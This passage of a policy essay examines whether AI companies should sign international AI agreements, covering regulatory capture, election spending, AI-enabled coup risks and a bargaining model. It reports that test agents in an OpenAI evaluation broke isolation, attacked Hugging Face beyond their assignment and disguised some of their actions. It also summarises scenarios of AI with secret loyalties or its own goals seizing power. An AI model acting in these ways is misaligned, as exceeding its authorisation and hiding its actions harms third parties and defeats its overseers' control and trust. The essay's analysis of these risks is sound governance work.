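A company may also break an agreement without anyone there deciding to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities by running tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's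 automatic scorer worked. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway.

The attribution problem therefore comes up again inside the company. A government can deny directing the company, and the company can deny directing its AI agents. Subordinates far from headquarters also did the damage at Amboyna, but a court could have tried them, as it could not try AI agents.

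A company's promise that its systems will never do something provides little assurance by itself, because the company cannot guarantee it. But it can promise to take precautions and to report what goes wrong. It can also promise to pay for any damage, whether or not it was careless, as states have promised to do when their spacecraft cause damage on the ground. Other parties could enforce a promise to pay without proving what the company knew.

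Reporting depends on reliable records, but the agents tampered with some of theirs. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, although every case METR saw was small.

Outsiders also needed the company's cooperation to learn any of this. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps, and METR says the company made no important cuts beyond those the report mentions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It stands by its conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

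A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report criticized OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law after serious incidents. METR has called for investigations that trace misbehavior back to its causes in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations could take weeks or months, and an agreement would need a rule for what the company may do with its models in the meantime.

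### Capturing the home state

A company could also try to change its government's position rather than evade it. AI executives and investors spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026 through two networks of super PACs, with poor results. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 seats.

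Leading the Future, whose donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two opposing networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York candidate who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but to an opponent who had also campaigned on AI safety.

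By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's sources thought the industry had realized how unpopular it was. The race of this kind on which Leading the Future spent the most was in South Carolina, where its $4.8 million effort to support a Republican failed. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

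Despite these results, the money may still have bought influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs support candidates who would win anyway, which rewards loyalty and makes the PACs look powerful. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, and the winners may remember that support when they vote on a treaty.

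Bremmer notes that Elon Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump return to office and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Musk left that role in May 2025 and fell out with the president within days.

Companies can also use less visible methods, such as agenda-setting, which means influencing which questions officials consider at all. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts, 15 of whom named agenda-setting. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. That count reflects what journalists noticed and does not measure how often a mechanism changed a decision.

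AI companies may influence a government more through its dependence on their technology and staff than through donations. A government that runs its ministries on one company's models will hesitate to punish that company. It will also want advisers who understand the technology, and most of them work in the industry. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including one each from OpenAI and Meta. If the inspectors under a settlement came from the same few companies and expected to return to them, they might be reluctant to report a violation.

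ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* claims that states now capture firms whose technology has become critical, rather than firms capturing states, and gives the Pentagon's action against Anthropic as an example. Singh and Reuel, in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, instead describe a state and a company as each able to strengthen or erode the other's power. Both kinds of capture can occur in the same country. The Pentagon punished Anthropic in the same year that the White House left safety standards largely to the companies.

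Other governments cannot prevent this, but they can make the agreement depend less on one country's goodwill. Foreign inspectors would still be at the data centers after an election. A long notice period before withdrawal would give the other parties time to respond, and might outlast the administration that wanted to leave.

### Outgrowing the state

A government can compel a company only because police officers, officials and the company's own employees carry out the government's orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what would happen if AI could replace such people. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many others, who can refuse, but a small group with sufficiently capable AI might need almost no one else's help.

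Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors:

- **Loyalty to leaders.** An organization could replace its staff with AI systems that obey its head, even when the orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone could train systems to serve a hidden master, and these systems might then spread through the government and the army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could be the only ones able to use AI that outperforms human experts at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

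The argument rests on the demanding assumptions that AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, that it obeys the people who control it, and that the group is too far ahead for anyone else's AI to stop it. Davidson and his co-authors think a group could gain such a lead quickly once AI automates AI research.

The head of an AI company could use AI to attempt a coup, but so could a president or a general, so this risk doesn't justify simply handing the models to a government. The analysis recommends rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and shared access, so that no single person has the best systems to themselves.

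Critics in the discussion of the report worry about the remedies, because an official could use the danger of a coup as a pretext for placing allies inside laboratories or racing to build AI first. Another commenter argues that the plotters might not end up in charge. They would have to trust AI to take power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so a system with its own goals might keep the power. The Hugging Face attack makes this more plausible, because plotters could not rely on agents that depart from their instructions.

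*The coup that arrived early* (2026) observes that exclusive access can arise without bad intentions. It cites Glasswing, an Anthropic program that gives selected organizations early use of a model that finds security flaws, so they can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. However, these organizations could watch one another, whereas nobody would be watching a single executive with sole access. The state also still had the power to compel Anthropic in June 2026, when a government letter made the company switch off its newest models within hours.

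A government might get little warning that it was losing the power to make an AI company obey, since the decisive abilities would first appear inside the company. Governments would therefore need to require audits and shared access while they still had that power. Once companies no longer had to obey, they would keep an agreement only as long as it suited them.

### What consent would cost

A made-up example shows when it makes sense to buy a company's consent. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 to states, a company would gain 20 by breaking it, and compelling the company would cost the states *c*. If *c* is 5, the states would compel the company and keep 95. If *c* is 60, they would pay up to 60 for its consent, and it would accept anything above 20. Splitting the difference evenly gives the company 40 and leaves the states 60.

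When *c* is between 20 and 100, the price is halfway between 20 and *c*, so the company can earn more by becoming harder to compel. If it raised *c* from 60 to 80, perhaps by moving computing power abroad or making ministries depend on its models, its price would rise from 40 to 50.

Suppose three such companies could each wreck the agreement alone. If each holds out for 40, their demands total 120, which is more than the agreement is worth. The states then give up, even though each company would have accepted 20. Each company may foresee this and still hope that the other two will lower their demands first.

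| What happens with three companies | Cost to states | What states keep |
|---|---|---|
| Each holds out for 40 | 120 | Nothing, because they abandon the agreement |
| Each accepts 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Two accept 20 and states compel the third at a cost of 60 | 100 | 0 |
| States first reduce the cost of compulsion to 5 each | 15, plus preparation | 85, minus preparation |

States could spend up to 45 on inspectors, legal powers and alternative suppliers and still do at least as well as if all three companies had accepted their minimum. They could also offer each company 25, or 75 in total, on condition that all three accept. Each company would then do better by accepting than by breaking the agreement. But the offer works only if the companies believe there will be no second, higher one.

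The example treats the states as a single actor, which overstates how readily they would compel the company. The home state would bear most of the losses from compulsion and receive only part of the benefit. If the United States got 40 of the 100 and had to bear a loss of 60 alone, it would not compel the company unless other governments made up the difference.

### What a seat would add

Bremmer and Suleyman base their case for companies as signatories largely on consent, and add that involving developers early would spare everyone harsher regulation later. In the example's terms, they assume that *c* is high. If it is, the company's consent is worth seeking, but a seat that lets the company block amendments is a bad way to get it, because the company can hold out again every time the rules need to change. Bremmer and Suleyman avoid this by reserving a final veto for states, so a company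 can express its views but cannot stop the others.

One argument is that AI safety is only as strong as the weakest country or company. This is a good reason for an agreement to cover every developer. But if any one company can ruin the agreement and states need all of them to consent, each can hold out for the terms it wants.

A second argument is about information. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI balance of power* points out that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do. A government that cannot estimate what a company would gain by breaking the rules cannot tell whether the company's stated minimum of 40 is real or a bluff. But a company bargaining for a seat has a strong incentive to exaggerate. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law, and two days later said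 it had no plans to leave. Woodruff's analysis suggests that governments should also discount threats to leave the United States. Embedded evaluators and a government's own experts are better sources, because they do not benefit when the company is offered more.

The case for a seat is stronger for verification. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack in such detail because OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts. Sharing evidence like this makes a company easier to compel, which weakens its bargaining position, so it will want something in return. A seat could be a suitable reward if the company would lose it for hiding evidence, much as Intelsat's members lost their rights when they stopped paying. A single payment would give the company no such reason to keep cooperating.

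The main objection in principle to making companies parties is that they lack democratic legitimacy. In *The AI sovereignty paradox at home and abroad* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Michael Froman writes that Americans have given the state a near monopoly on violence, and that the democratic process alone decides how to use it. He leaves open whether people should trust a government or a company more to decide how to use AI. But voters can remove a government, while nobody in Norway or Kenya can vote out Anthropic's board. The objection is weaker if companies get a seat without a vote. It also counts against unelected governments, although international law still treats them as representing their people.

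The risk of capture is harder to assess. The findings of Birhane and colleagues and Wei and colleagues are a good reason not to let companies draft the rules, but most of the methods they describe don't require a seat at the talks. A company without one could still lobby its home state in private. With a seat, it might have to state its position in front of governments that could challenge it. That advantage depends on open meetings and published submissions, because in closed sessions a seat would only give the company another place to lobby.

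The bargaining example also supports the objection that giving companies a seat can reward threats. If states admit companies because they can wreck an agreement, other companies will try to acquire the same ability. States could instead admit only companies that had already accepted inspectors and liability for their systems. They would then have to exclude even the most powerful developer until it did the same, which they could do safely only if they could compel it to comply in the meantime.
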